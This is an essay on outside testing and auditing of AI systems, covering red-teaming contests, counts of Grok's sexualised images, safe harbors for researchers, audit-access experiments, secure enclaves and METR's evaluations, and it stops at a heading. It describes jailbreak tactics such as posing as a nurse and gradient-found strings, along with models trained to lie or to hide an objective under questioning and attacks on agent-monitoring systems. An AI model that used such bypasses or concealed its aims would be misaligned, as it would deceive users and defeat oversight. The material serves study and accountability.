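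Suppose each chatbot has a million ordinary conversations. If 200 of A's users try the role-play, A fails 200 × 0.30 = 60 times, while if 50,000 of B's users ask about the painkiller, B fails 50,000 × 0.02 = 1,000 times. B therefore fails almost 17 times as often as A in ordinary use. To estimate prevalence, an evaluator needs to know what users ask, which requires a representative sample of real conversations or a good field test.

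Attack success rates also depend on the rules of the contest. They rise when contestants copy an attack that works and fall when prizes go only to new attacks. The denominator matters too. At DEF CON 31, accepted submissions made up 42% of all submissions but only 15% of all conversations, and neither figure is the probability that a chatbot will mislead a given user.

### The charge of "security theater"

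In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) reviewed six red-teaming exercises, including DEF CON 31, and 104 research papers. They found no agreement on what red-teaming should cover, who should do it or what testers should report. All six exercises found problems, but only three led to published examples of harmful behaviour. None led a developer to withhold a model, although some of the models were already public.

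Feffer and colleagues worry most about what happens after red-teaming. Developers often gave few details of their fixes, so outsiders could not tell whether the problems had been dealt with. A company could then cite its red-teaming as reassurance without revealing what the testers had found or what it had changed. The researchers call this "approval-stamping" and argue that treating red-teaming as an answer to every risk verges on "security theater", a display of precaution that offers little protection.

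They still support red-teaming, which in every case exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They propose that organisers state before the exercise which version of the model they are testing, what flaw they are looking for and how much risk is acceptable. Afterwards, organisers should say who will see the report, who must fix the problems and how anyone will check the fixes. By these criteria, DEF CON 31 had clear tasks but weak reporting and follow-up.

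Kennedy and colleagues, who include staff of the organisers Humane Intelligence and IMDA, accept that red-teaming "is not a silver bullet". They argue that public events help because in-house teams may lack diversity and rely on the developer's own idea of harm, and because general lists of harms may not fit local conditions. Singapore's event supports both points, but neither addresses the complaint about reporting and follow-up.

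An event the same group ran in October 2024 shows why the complaint matters. At a security conference in Virginia, red-teamers drawn from the 30 highest scorers in the ARIA contest attacked products from four companies. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, they found 139 new ways to break AI systems, but the government never published the results, reportedly for political reasons. Kennedy and colleagues later described the event's design but did not list the flaws.

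AI Village changed the format for its 2024 event. It conceded in the announcement that a developer can dismiss any single bad answer as "statistically irrelevant", and asked contestants for datasets showing that a model tended to fail. Contestants tested OLMo, an open model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, and had to show that it did not behave as its documentation claimed. A panel that included the institute's staff ruled on each report, independent experts could help to settle disputes, and the organisers promised to publish all the data.

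*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 495 participants filed 200 reports and earned $7,400. Many at first submitted a single prompt that had worked, so the panel began paying $50 for interesting examples and $500 for evidence of a systematic flaw. Participants then produced so many attacks on the safeguards that the panel stopped paying $50 for those. One security engineer, frustrated at first, learned to build systematic evidence and earned $2,350.

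This format addresses much of the objection, since it has a stated scope, a standard of evidence and a recorded decision on each report. However, the developer still helps judge reports about its own model. The format also depends on documentation that makes ambitious claims. The organisers deliberately wrote claims that OLMo could not meet, but contestants would have few claims to test if a company's documentation promised little.

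### Did developers fix the flaws?

There is little public evidence that these events lead to fixes. The 2024 event led to decisions about OLMo's documentation, which can warn users about a flaw but does not remove it. While reviewing reports, the panel also discovered that the organisers had connected OLMo's safety filter too permissively. When the filter detected a harmful request, it sent OLMo an instruction to refuse, rather than blocking the answer itself.

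Outsiders can't check whether successful attacks from DEF CON 31 still work on later versions of the same models, because the model names are missing. In Singapore, IMDA recommended that developers test in more languages and planned to turn its data into a fixed benchmark that others could repeat. Its 2026 event examined data leaks, so the results can't show whether the biases found in 2024 remain.

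The clearest fix that Feffer and colleagues found came from outside public red-teaming events. Researchers discovered a way to make ChatGPT reveal its training data and told OpenAI. OpenAI made the attack less likely to work only after the researchers published their paper, 90 days after first reporting the problem. It also changed its terms of use to forbid the attack, which illustrates why people who find flaws independently need a safe way to report them.

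## Researchers who test without the developer's permission

Unlike the companies at DEF CON 31, which had volunteered their models, Elon Musk's AI company xAI had not agreed to any testing when outsiders counted the sexualised images that its chatbot Grok was making in January 2026. Grok has an account on X, the social network that xAI then owned. Users could show it a photo of a stranger and ask it to remove the clothes, and Grok would post the result publicly. Such requests surged after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December 2025. Grok posted over 4.4 million images in the next nine days, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation.

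### Counting Grok's images

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online abuse, drew a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had posted between 29 December and 8 January. It classified them with AI assistance and manual review, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). CCDH counted an image as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual.

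The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the results. CCDH found 12,995 sexualised images, of which 101 probably showed children. It then applied those shares to everything Grok had posted in the period, about 4.62 million images:

12,995 ÷ 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million sexualised images

101 ÷ 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 23,300 sexualised images of children

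Conger and colleagues made a separate count, and Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports another by deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh.

| Who counted | Images examined | What counted | Result | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | Random sample of 20,000 from 11 days | Sexualised images of anyone | 3.0 million | 11,400 |
| The New York Times | 525,000 from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 1.8 million in nine days | 8,300 |
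| Genevieve Oh | One day in early January | "Sexually suggestive or nudifying" images | – | 6,700 |

The three counts covered different days and used different definitions, but their hourly rates differ by less than a factor of two, so the scale of the problem is fairly certain.

Sampling error adds little uncertainty to CCDH's total, about 30,000 images either way. It matters more for the estimate for children, because that rests on 101 images. The 95% range for that estimate is roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

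Classifier errors could shift the total further. *Industrial-Scale Abuse* (2026) reports an F1 score of 95% for the classifier, which combines the share of flagged images that really were sexualised with the share of sexualised images that were caught. A classifier with that score might flag too many images or too few, so by a rough calculation the true total could be anywhere from 2.7 to 3.3 million.

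CCDH's definition also means that three million is not the number of victims or of illegal images. As Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes, CCDH did not assess whether people had consented, so a swimsuit picture that a woman requested of herself would count. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but 23,000 is the middle of a range, and CCDH was not applying a legal definition. On the other hand, the count leaves out everything people made privately in Grok's app or on its website.

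Even so, CCDH measured how often a system produced a certain kind of output in real use, which red-teaming contests cannot do. CCDH could do this because Grok posted its images in public. Most chatbots reply in private, and only the developer can draw a random sample of those conversations.

### What xAI and the regulators did

On 8 January X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users. The following week X said that nobody could use the account to generate images of real people in bikinis or similar clothing, and declared "zero tolerance" for non-consensual nudity. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not apply to Grok's app or website. X and xAI did not respond to the Times's requests for comment. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 images of children in CCDH's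 sample were still on X, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month, according to research*.

CCDH published its count on 22 January, so it cannot have prompted these restrictions. Several governments had begun investigating by then. The count had a clearer influence in the Netherlands, where somebody brought a court case after its release, according to Tech Policy Press' *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-Generated Sexual Abuse Content*. xAI's lawyers described the company's new safeguards in a letter, but the judge thought the safeguards might not go far enough. The Record's *Dutch court threatens xAI with fines over Grok's nonconsensual nude images* reports that on 26 March the judge ordered xAI to stop Grok from undressing people in images without their consent, with a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €10 million.

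Canada's privacy commissioner concluded in June that the deepfakes broke privacy law, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* (2026). The European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok, but had not reached a decision by early December. Vergnolle points out that none of the three annual risk reports X had published under EU law mentioned Grok. In November, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, now the parent company. According to Popular AI's *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (2026), both states allege that the companies misled consumers about Grok's safeguards, and the claims are unresolved.

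Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened its investigation on 12 January and planned its own tests of X and Grok for February and March, using accounts and devices it controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*. The investigation covers X but not xAI, because the Online Safety Act limits Ofcom's power over images that people create with a standalone chatbot, as MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026) explains. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that by mid-October the regulator had made no finding on illegal content. It had found that some users who had not proved their age could still see pornography, but this was not directly related to the reports about Grok, and X fixed it at once.

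### Does naming a company work?

The best-known evidence that uninvited testing can improve products comes from facial analysis. For *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru used photographs of members of African and European parliaments to test commercial programs from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ that classify a face as male or female. The worst programs misclassified about a third of the darker-skinned women but almost none of the lighter-skinned men. The paper named the companies alongside their results.

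The follow-up, *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019), tested the three companies' systems again on the same photographs. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and their overall error rates by 5.72 to 8.3 points. The follow-up also tested systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not examined. Amazon's had an error rate of 31.37% for darker-skinned women and 8.66% overall, and Kairos's had 22.50% and 6.60%.

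This suggests that publicity worked, but the evidence is weaker than an experiment would provide. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos on these photographs the first time, so they might also have been improving. The named companies knew the researchers' benchmark and could have tuned their programs to it, which would improve the score more than the product. Still, a fall of 17.7 points or more at all three companies in so short a time is hard to explain by chance. A follow-up on Grok would be harder, since outsiders cannot count the images that people make in its app.

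### What uninvited testers risk

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues describe the risks for people who test AI systems without permission. The most immediate is losing an account. The terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited much of what a safety tester does, such as trying to get past a model's safeguards. The paper reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney did so most often. It repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen, a co-author of the paper, who had shown that its image generator could reproduce copyrighted images. The company gave suspended users no refunds and barred their credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard for them to open new accounts.

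A developer could also sue. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows civil claims against people who use a computer without authorisation, and a company might argue that breaking its terms ends the authorisation. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical locks on copyrighted material, and a developer might treat a safety filter as such a lock. It is unclear whether either argument would succeed against someone who only typed prompts. But when The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI accused the newspaper of hacking ChatGPT to gather its evidence.

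Researchers asked for an exemption from section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act to study bias in generative AI. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against it, and the Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, agreed. The Office reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control over their platforms, which an exemption would not change. The decision left researchers without the legal certainty they had wanted, though it did not make their research illegal.

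Some tests are crimes whether or not the developer permits them. Asking an image generator for child sexual abuse material can be illegal even for a tester who wants to prove that the safeguards fail. CCDH avoided this problem by analysing images that other people had requested.

Longpre and colleagues base much of their account on informal discussions with colleagues, and acknowledge that these left out people who had been too worried to start such research. They describe researchers who choose milder topics, share findings only with close contacts, and prefer models with downloadable weights because no company can suspend a copy on the researcher's own computer. Their examples of actual lawsuits against researchers come from computer security and social media. In one of the clearest cases, which involved X, Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over its collection of data on hate speech. A court dismissed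 the case, but an appeal was still pending when CCDH published its count of Grok's images. AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group, says that X blocked its work on sexualised images (Marsh, *Sexualized images on X*), even though EU law entitles some researchers to platform data.

### The two safe harbors

Longpre and colleagues propose that each company make two promises. The first, a legal safe harbor, is not to sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows the company's rules for reporting flaws. The company would treat such research as authorised under the computer misuse law, make no claim under section 1201, and waive any terms of service that forbid the work. If somebody else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the research had been done in good faith.

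The second, a technical safe harbor, protects the researcher's account. The company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith researchers, give them a transparent appeal if it suspended them, and restore accounts it had closed by mistake. It would also promise not to restrict research because the results might hurt its interests.

In return, researchers would test only the systems the company had listed, avoid harming users, leave other people's data alone and report flaws promptly. They would keep a flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

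Both promises would cover any behaviour that the company's usage policy forbids, including hate speech and dangerous advice. Most existing protections covered only traditional security flaws, such as breaking into another user's account. Anthropic and Meta also kept "sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith. Longpre and colleagues consider removing that discretion the most important condition of a legal safe harbor, because a company could otherwise withdraw its protection from anyone whose findings embarrassed it.

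A company's promise cannot protect anyone from criminal prosecution, so Longpre and colleagues ask governments to provide their own guidance or legislation. The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security researchers, but that policy may not cover a study of bias or bad medical advice.

### One flaw, from discovery to other developers

Under these rules, an outsider could report a flaw as follows. The example is invented.

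1. A pharmacologist at a university wants to know whether a chatbot reveals lethal doses. She registers the project with the developer, giving her name, university, subject, timetable and the key that identifies her account.
2. She finds that posing as a nurse gets past the refusal in 7 of 50 attempts. She records the wording, the model version, the settings and the date, because one success might be a fluke that the developer cannot reproduce.
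3. The developer's monitoring system flags her account for questions about poison. Staff find her registration, see that the questions match it, and leave the account open.
4. She sends the developer her records and an explanation of who could be harmed, and they agree on 90 days of confidentiality.
5. She tries the trick on three other chatbots, after registering with their developers, and it works on two. She reports it to both.
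6. The first developer announces a fix. She repeats the 50 attempts, and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be as high as 6%, so she also tries new wordings before she publishes.

The process is most likely to fail at step 5. The same attack often works on several models, as the hijacking contest showed, but companies have different reporting channels and deadlines, and some may never answer. If one developer publishes its fix early, others can learn the attack from it and use it on models that are still vulnerable. Computer security solved a similar problem with coordination centres, such as Carnegie Mellon University's, which has operated since 1988. A centre receives the report, identifies the affected companies, alerts them all in confidence and sets a common publication date. The 2024 safe harbor proposal includes no such centre, so the researcher would have to coordinate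 the companies alone.

Earlier proposals also borrowed from computer security. The Algorithmic Justice League (AJL) published a report on using "bug bounties", or rewards for reporting flaws, for harms caused by algorithms. In 2023, the Hacking Policy Council proposed that developers should get time to fix AI flaws before they are made public, as software companies do.

Keeping a flaw confidential makes sense when few people know about it. In Grok's case, thousands of users were already exploiting the flaw in public, so keeping quiet for 90 days would have protected xAI's reputation but not the people in the pictures.

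### Could bad actors claim protection?

Developers have reason to worry that a criminal caught extracting instructions for a poison will claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues answer that a safe harbor should depend on what people did, which a court can judge afterwards. It would not protect someone who sold the instructions, hid the flaw or broke the law, and the company could still sue them.

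This is a good answer for the legal safe harbor, which takes effect only after the event. It is less convincing for the technical one, because a person who has learned how to make a poison still knows it after losing the account. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggest checks in advance. Universities or nonprofits could vet researchers and take responsibility for any misuse of their accounts. Alternatively, researchers could register their projects. The company could then suspend a flagged account if it had no registration. If it had one, the company could check whether the person belonged to a recognised institution, whether the questions fitted the project, and whether the person had broken the reporting rules. Ideally, an independent reviewer would hear appeals within about 30 days.

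These checks would make abuse harder, but they would also exclude some of the people the proposal is meant to help, such as Southen, a freelance artist who belongs to no recognised research institution. Longpre and colleagues concede that the balance between wider testing and misuse needs more empirical study.

### Who has adopted the remedies?

The proposal had an early but partial success. In January 2024, after seeing a draft, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". The other companies offered less when Longpre and colleagues published their comparison that March:

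| Developer | Legal protection for testers | Appeal against suspension |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research and some safety research, with unclear limits | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security research, at the company's sole discretion | None found |
| Meta | Security and privacy flaws, at the company's sole discretion | None found |
| Cohere | No formal promise, but its policy allowed attacks if testers reported harmful outputs immediately | None found |
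| Google | None | None found |
| Inflection | None | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | Yes |

None of the seven developers offered both safe harbors in full. OpenAI's wording came closest to offering the legal safe harbor, although the word "academic" leaves it unclear whether a journalist would qualify. Researchers can ask again for an exemption under US copyright law in the next review, due in 2027.

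## An experiment on how much access an auditor needs

A safe harbor protects outsiders who test a chatbot, but it gives them no more access to the system than a customer has. In 2024 Casper and colleagues argued that such black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, partly because a tester who finds no failures has still tried only a tiny share of the possible inputs.

They illustrate this with sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot changes its answers after a user mentions being conservative or liberal. With black-box access, the auditor can only compare many answers and look for a slant. With access to the model's activations, the auditor can train a small program to guess the user's politics from them. If the program can't do better than chance, the model probably isn't tracking the user's politics,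 which is evidence that its answers won't depend on them even for questions the auditor hasn't tested. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a better program might have succeeded.

White-box attacks also find different failures. Human testers usually write in ordinary language, while gradient-based searches produce strings that look like gibberish but still get past a model's refusals. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were computed on an open model and then used against the closed ones. Auditors with only black-box access can therefore sometimes use white-box methods too.

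Besides losing trade secrets, developers worry about exposing private data and about misuse of a leaked model. Some leaks are hard to foresee. For example, Casper and colleagues note that an auditor who never sees a model's weights might still be able to reconstruct them from certain products of weights and activations. But they doubt that auditors are the greatest risk, because rival companies regularly try to recruit each other's researchers.

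*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the necessary minimum and says it carries less risk than deeper access, works on any kind of model, and shows how the system would really behave. Both papers draw on earlier research, and neither measures how much an audit improves with each level of access.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tried to measure how much access an auditor needs. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, had a grant from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. They used models they had trained themselves or whose weights anyone can download, so they needed no company's permission to examine the models' internals.

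### How the experiment worked

A neural network processes an input in stages called layers. The layers between the input and the output are its hidden layers, and their activations are what an auditor sees when looking inside. Goyal and colleagues simulated auditors with different views of these layers:

1. They chose something to audit, such as how differently a model treats two groups, and a way to score the auditor's accuracy.
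2. They built a "probe", a small neural network that takes whatever the auditor can see and produces a conclusion.
3. They varied three resources. Access began with the model's final answer, then added its probabilities or raw score, then its hidden layers one at a time, starting nearest the output. Data meant the number of queries. Compute meant the size of the probe, measured by its number of parameters (essentially its weights).
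4. They trained a probe for every combination of the three and tested it on cases it had not seen. They ran each combination 64 times, with different random choices.
5. They looked for the best score at each combination, since a poor score might reflect a badly designed probe.
6. They drew lines through combinations that scored equally well, much as a contour line on a map joins points of equal height.

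These lines show whether extra queries can make up for a lack of access to the model's hidden layers, and how many it would take. If 3,000 queries without that access work as well as 100 with it, a company that refuses to open its model could offer more queries instead. If no number of queries is enough, the auditor needs access to the hidden layers.

### Estimating a fairness gap

For the first audit, Goyal and colleagues measured the demographic parity gap, which is the absolute difference between two groups' average predictions. If a program approves 50% of one group and 40% of another, the gap is 0.10.

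The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data. Each classifier took five numbers, one of which gave the person's group, and output yes or no. The researchers rewarded or penalised unequal treatment during training to produce a wide range of gaps between the groups. They then trained probes on 1,155 of these classifiers and tested them on another 253. For each estimate, a probe received the classifier's outputs for between 4 and 100 queries, half from each group.

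Access to the classifier's internals reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for probes with at least 10,000 parameters. Larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries.

The benefit of more queries follows from basic statistics. Suppose the true approval rates are 50% and 40%, and an auditor makes 50 random queries per group. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the estimated gap, is:

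√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 50 + 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.10

The chance error is as large as the gap itself, so the auditor could easily find no gap at all, or one twice the true size. To estimate the gap to within 0.02, with 95% confidence, the auditor needs:

1.96² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 4,700 queries per group

Access to hidden layers does little to reduce this error, because the gap depends only on the outputs. For most systems, 9,400 queries cost little if the developer doesn't cap them or suspend the account. An auditor measuring this kind of gap should usually negotiate a high query limit before requesting access to the model's internals.

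The finding that fairness audits need compute is less convincing. In the main analysis, a probe with 100 queries received 5,450 numbers, mostly distances between pairs of queries and their answers. A probe meant to have 500 parameters needed 5,457 just to have one neuron in each layer, and such a narrow network can learn very little. The researchers tried three other ways of presenting the queries, but the smallest probes were just as narrow. An auditor can also subtract one group's average from the other's without using a neural network.

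The probes were also trained on over a thousand similar classifiers with known gaps, an advantage real auditors rarely have. This training let them partly predict what a new classifier would look like.

### Catching a developer who swaps the answers

The second audit dealt with a dishonest developer. If an auditor submits one applicant's details, but the developer secretly runs the system on a different applicant's details and returns that result, the auditor's record of the system is false, however many queries it contains. This undermines the claim that black-box results show how a system behaves.

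Goyal and colleagues trained another 1,500 small classifiers for this test. For each query, the simulated developer substituted a similar input that produced the opposite answer with about the same confidence. The probe then had to classify the response as genuine or not.

Each probe was scored by AUROC, the probability that it rates a random dishonest response as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect. Probes that saw only the classifier's yes-or-no answer scored about 0.50, regardless of data or compute. On average, the classifier's raw score added 0.08 to the AUROC, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. The layer nearest the input probably helped because it retains more information about which input the classifier had actually received.

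Even with full access, the average was therefore only about 0.69, though it includes probes trained on a single query per classifier. Adding training queries improved results until there were about 100 per classifier, but making the probes larger rarely helped.

The access an auditor needs also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. In an earlier version of the test, the developer swapped in the nearest input that had the opposite answer, without matching the confidence. These substitutes tended to be borderline cases with raw scores close to zero, so an auditor could catch nearly all of them from the raw score alone.

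The score of 0.50 may underestimate black-box auditors, because the probe judged each response separately. A human auditor could send many similar queries and look for answers that don't fit the pattern. The experiment may also overestimate auditors who see activations, because the simulated developer handed over real activations from the wrong input. A more determined developer might invent activations to match the query. Goyal and colleagues expect this to be harder than changing one answer, but they didn't test it.

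### Detecting lies

The third audit used four large language models with between 24 and 72 billion parameters: Mistral Small 3.1, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5. The transcripts came from an existing dataset, Liars' Bench. In each one, a user asks whether a simple statement is true, and hidden instructions tell the model either to be truthful or to deceive. In one transcript, Llama was told to deceive, and it denied that Bishkek was a city and called it a type of Kyrgyz cuisine. The probe had access to the user's question and the model's reply, but not the hidden instructions.

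These are the average AUROC scores across the four models for the largest probes:

| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Reply text | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Text and word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Text, probabilities and the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Text, probabilities and all six hidden layers sampled | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Most of the benefit came from one hidden layer, and making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. On average, a probe with one hidden layer and 100 transcripts did slightly better than a probe with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. For Mistral, however, 3,000 transcripts without hidden layers (0.88) beat 100 transcripts with one (0.85). Goyal and colleagues conclude that an access requirement based on one model may be wrong for another.

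This comparison is unfair to black-box auditors. Every lie in the test was a wrong answer to a simple factual question, so an auditor with an encyclopedia could have spotted nearly all of them from the text. The black-box probe could not check facts because it received only a compressed count of the words in each reply, so its score of 0.86 does not show the limits of black-box access.

The transcripts also take a lot of work to produce, because each reply must be labeled as a lie or not. A higher query limit would not give auditors these labels.

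Goyal and colleagues then tested the probes on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. The average score for probes with all the data and all the hidden layers fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one new test, a user asked a multiple-choice question about dangerous knowledge and stated a harmful purpose, and the model lied by choosing an option other than its usual one. Llama probes that used the text and word probabilities scored 0.57 on these lies, while those that used all the hidden layers scored 0.49. More training data also tended to make probes that used hidden layers slightly worse at detecting new kinds of lies.

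The probes may have learned to detect a model that had been told to lie, since the hidden instructions affect its activations. A model that deceives users for some other reason might not show the same pattern. This is a serious problem for auditors, who seldom know in advance what kind of lie to look for.

### How far the results carry

Two of the three audits used classifiers with five inputs and three hidden layers, which are much smaller than the models behind chatbots. The statistical argument about fairness gaps applies to systems of any size, but no such argument exists for the manipulation results, so the most revealing layer in a small classifier may not be the most revealing in a language model.

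The score at each combination of resources is also only a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve, because someone may find a better probe or a completely different method, such as the encyclopedia. A better black-box method would change how much extra data makes up for less access, so regulators shouldn't copy the measured amounts into a rule. Goyal and colleagues offer their method as a template and recommend that rules specify access, data and compute together for each type of audit.

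The experiment doesn't settle the argument that Casper and colleagues began. Its simulated auditors could see activations, but they could not calculate gradients, fine-tune the model or read its training data. The small benefit from deeper layers therefore doesn't show how useful those methods would be. The simulated auditors also always knew which problem they were looking for.

### The auditing game

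In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic had four teams investigate a model with a hidden objective. The researchers had trained it on invented documents about reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. According to the documents, reward models give higher scores to answers with odd habits, such as recommending films or using needless decimals (a similar model built later told a user that July has 31.0 days). The researchers then trained the model to adopt these habits and conceal the reason.

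Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the weights and training data discovered the objective, while the team limited to ordinary queries did not. This supports the case for deeper access, but the comparison is small, and the teams may have differed in skill. Because the successful team also had the training data, the result doesn't show how much the weights helped.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model using Llama 3.3. They trained it to withstand questioning by an automated interrogator, and it almost never confessed, even when the interrogator had been given the secret. They also tried the indirect methods of having the model write the user's side of the conversation and having it complete a passage about why "the assistant" behaves strangely. These methods had revealed relevant information in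 1.2% and 11.4% of attempts in the original study, but both almost always failed on the new model.

Sheshadri and colleagues then examined the model's activations with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates them into components called features. One feature became active when the model showed its odd habits. But it also responded to chemistry and other technical subjects, so an auditor who didn't know the secret might have missed its meaning. They replicated the model but didn't run a new game with teams, and say they don't know whether the feature would have helped.

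*AuditBench* (2026), a larger comparison, gave a different result. It used AI agents to investigate 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. Black-box tools that helped the agents question a model performed best overall, while white-box tools helped with some models. Agents also sometimes failed to use relevant evidence their tools had found, so deeper access is of limited value to an auditor who can't interpret the results.

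The results also depended on how the researchers had trained each model to behave badly and hide it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that tools that work on deliberately implanted behaviours may work less well on ones that arise naturally.

### Giving access without giving away the model

Auditors don't necessarily need their own copy of a model to examine it closely. Casper and colleagues suggest that developers give auditors a mock version to develop tests on, then run those tests on the real model. Auditors could also work in a secure room at the company, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors visit nuclear sites. Confidentiality contracts and rules against conflicts of interest would add legal protection, as they do in financial auditing.

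These measures mainly protect the developer. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that evaluators have secrets too. Under the mock-model proposal, the developer must read and approve the auditor's code. A developer that has seen the test questions could tune its model to them.

A secure enclave can protect both the developer's model and the evaluator's questions. It is an isolated part of a computer that even the computer's operator is not supposed to be able to look into. Both sides send in their material encrypted. The hardware produces a signed record of the software running inside, called an attestation, which both sides can check before they unlock their material. The model then answers the questions inside the enclave, and only the agreed results come out.

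An attestation could also make it harder for a developer to swap answers, because it can show that the agreed program ran on the auditor's own questions. It can't show that customers use the same model unless the developer also runs the public version in an enclave.

Early trials showed that the idea worked but was expensive. *Attestable Audits* (2025) ran three standard tests in enclaves on Amazon's cloud, at 21.7 times the cost of running them normally on graphics processors. Most of the extra cost came from using ordinary processors instead. On the same type of processor, the enclave roughly doubled the cost. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a 2024 pilot that the nonprofit ran with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, using graphics processors that support enclaves. The pilot used GPT-2, an old public model, and public biology questions, so neither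 side risked exposing a secret.

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a trial that used a proprietary model and confidential test questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see their questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* identifies the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested it with unpublished questions from MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the model with its own questions.

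The trial protected the evaluators' questions, but it gave them only black-box access. A white-box audit would be harder to run this way, because auditors often decide what to examine next after seeing an intermediate result, and each result that leaves the enclave might reveal something about the weights. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) warns of another possible leak, in which an attacker infers what a language model is processing from the time it takes to produce each token. In the Google trial, the enclaves ran on Google's own cloud, so the evaluators had to trust the attestation to expose any interference by the company they were testing.

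Secrecy also makes it harder to act on the findings. Google couldn't see the model's responses either, so its engineers would have no example to study if the model failed a question. The evaluators could give them one, but that would reveal a question the evaluators might want to reuse.

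## METR's work inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have both let a few people from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) see company secrets, and then controlled what those people could publish. A secure enclave, by contrast, protects secrets by keeping evaluators away from them. METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests how well AI systems carry out long tasks by themselves, including dangerous ones such as cyberattacks.

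METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its work, includes pre-release tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, as well as exercises in which its staff attacked the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. One METR employee spent three weeks on Anthropic's system, and another spent three weeks on OpenAI's with a colleague from Redwood Research, an independent research group. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this.

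For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report within those limits.

### Four sets of terms

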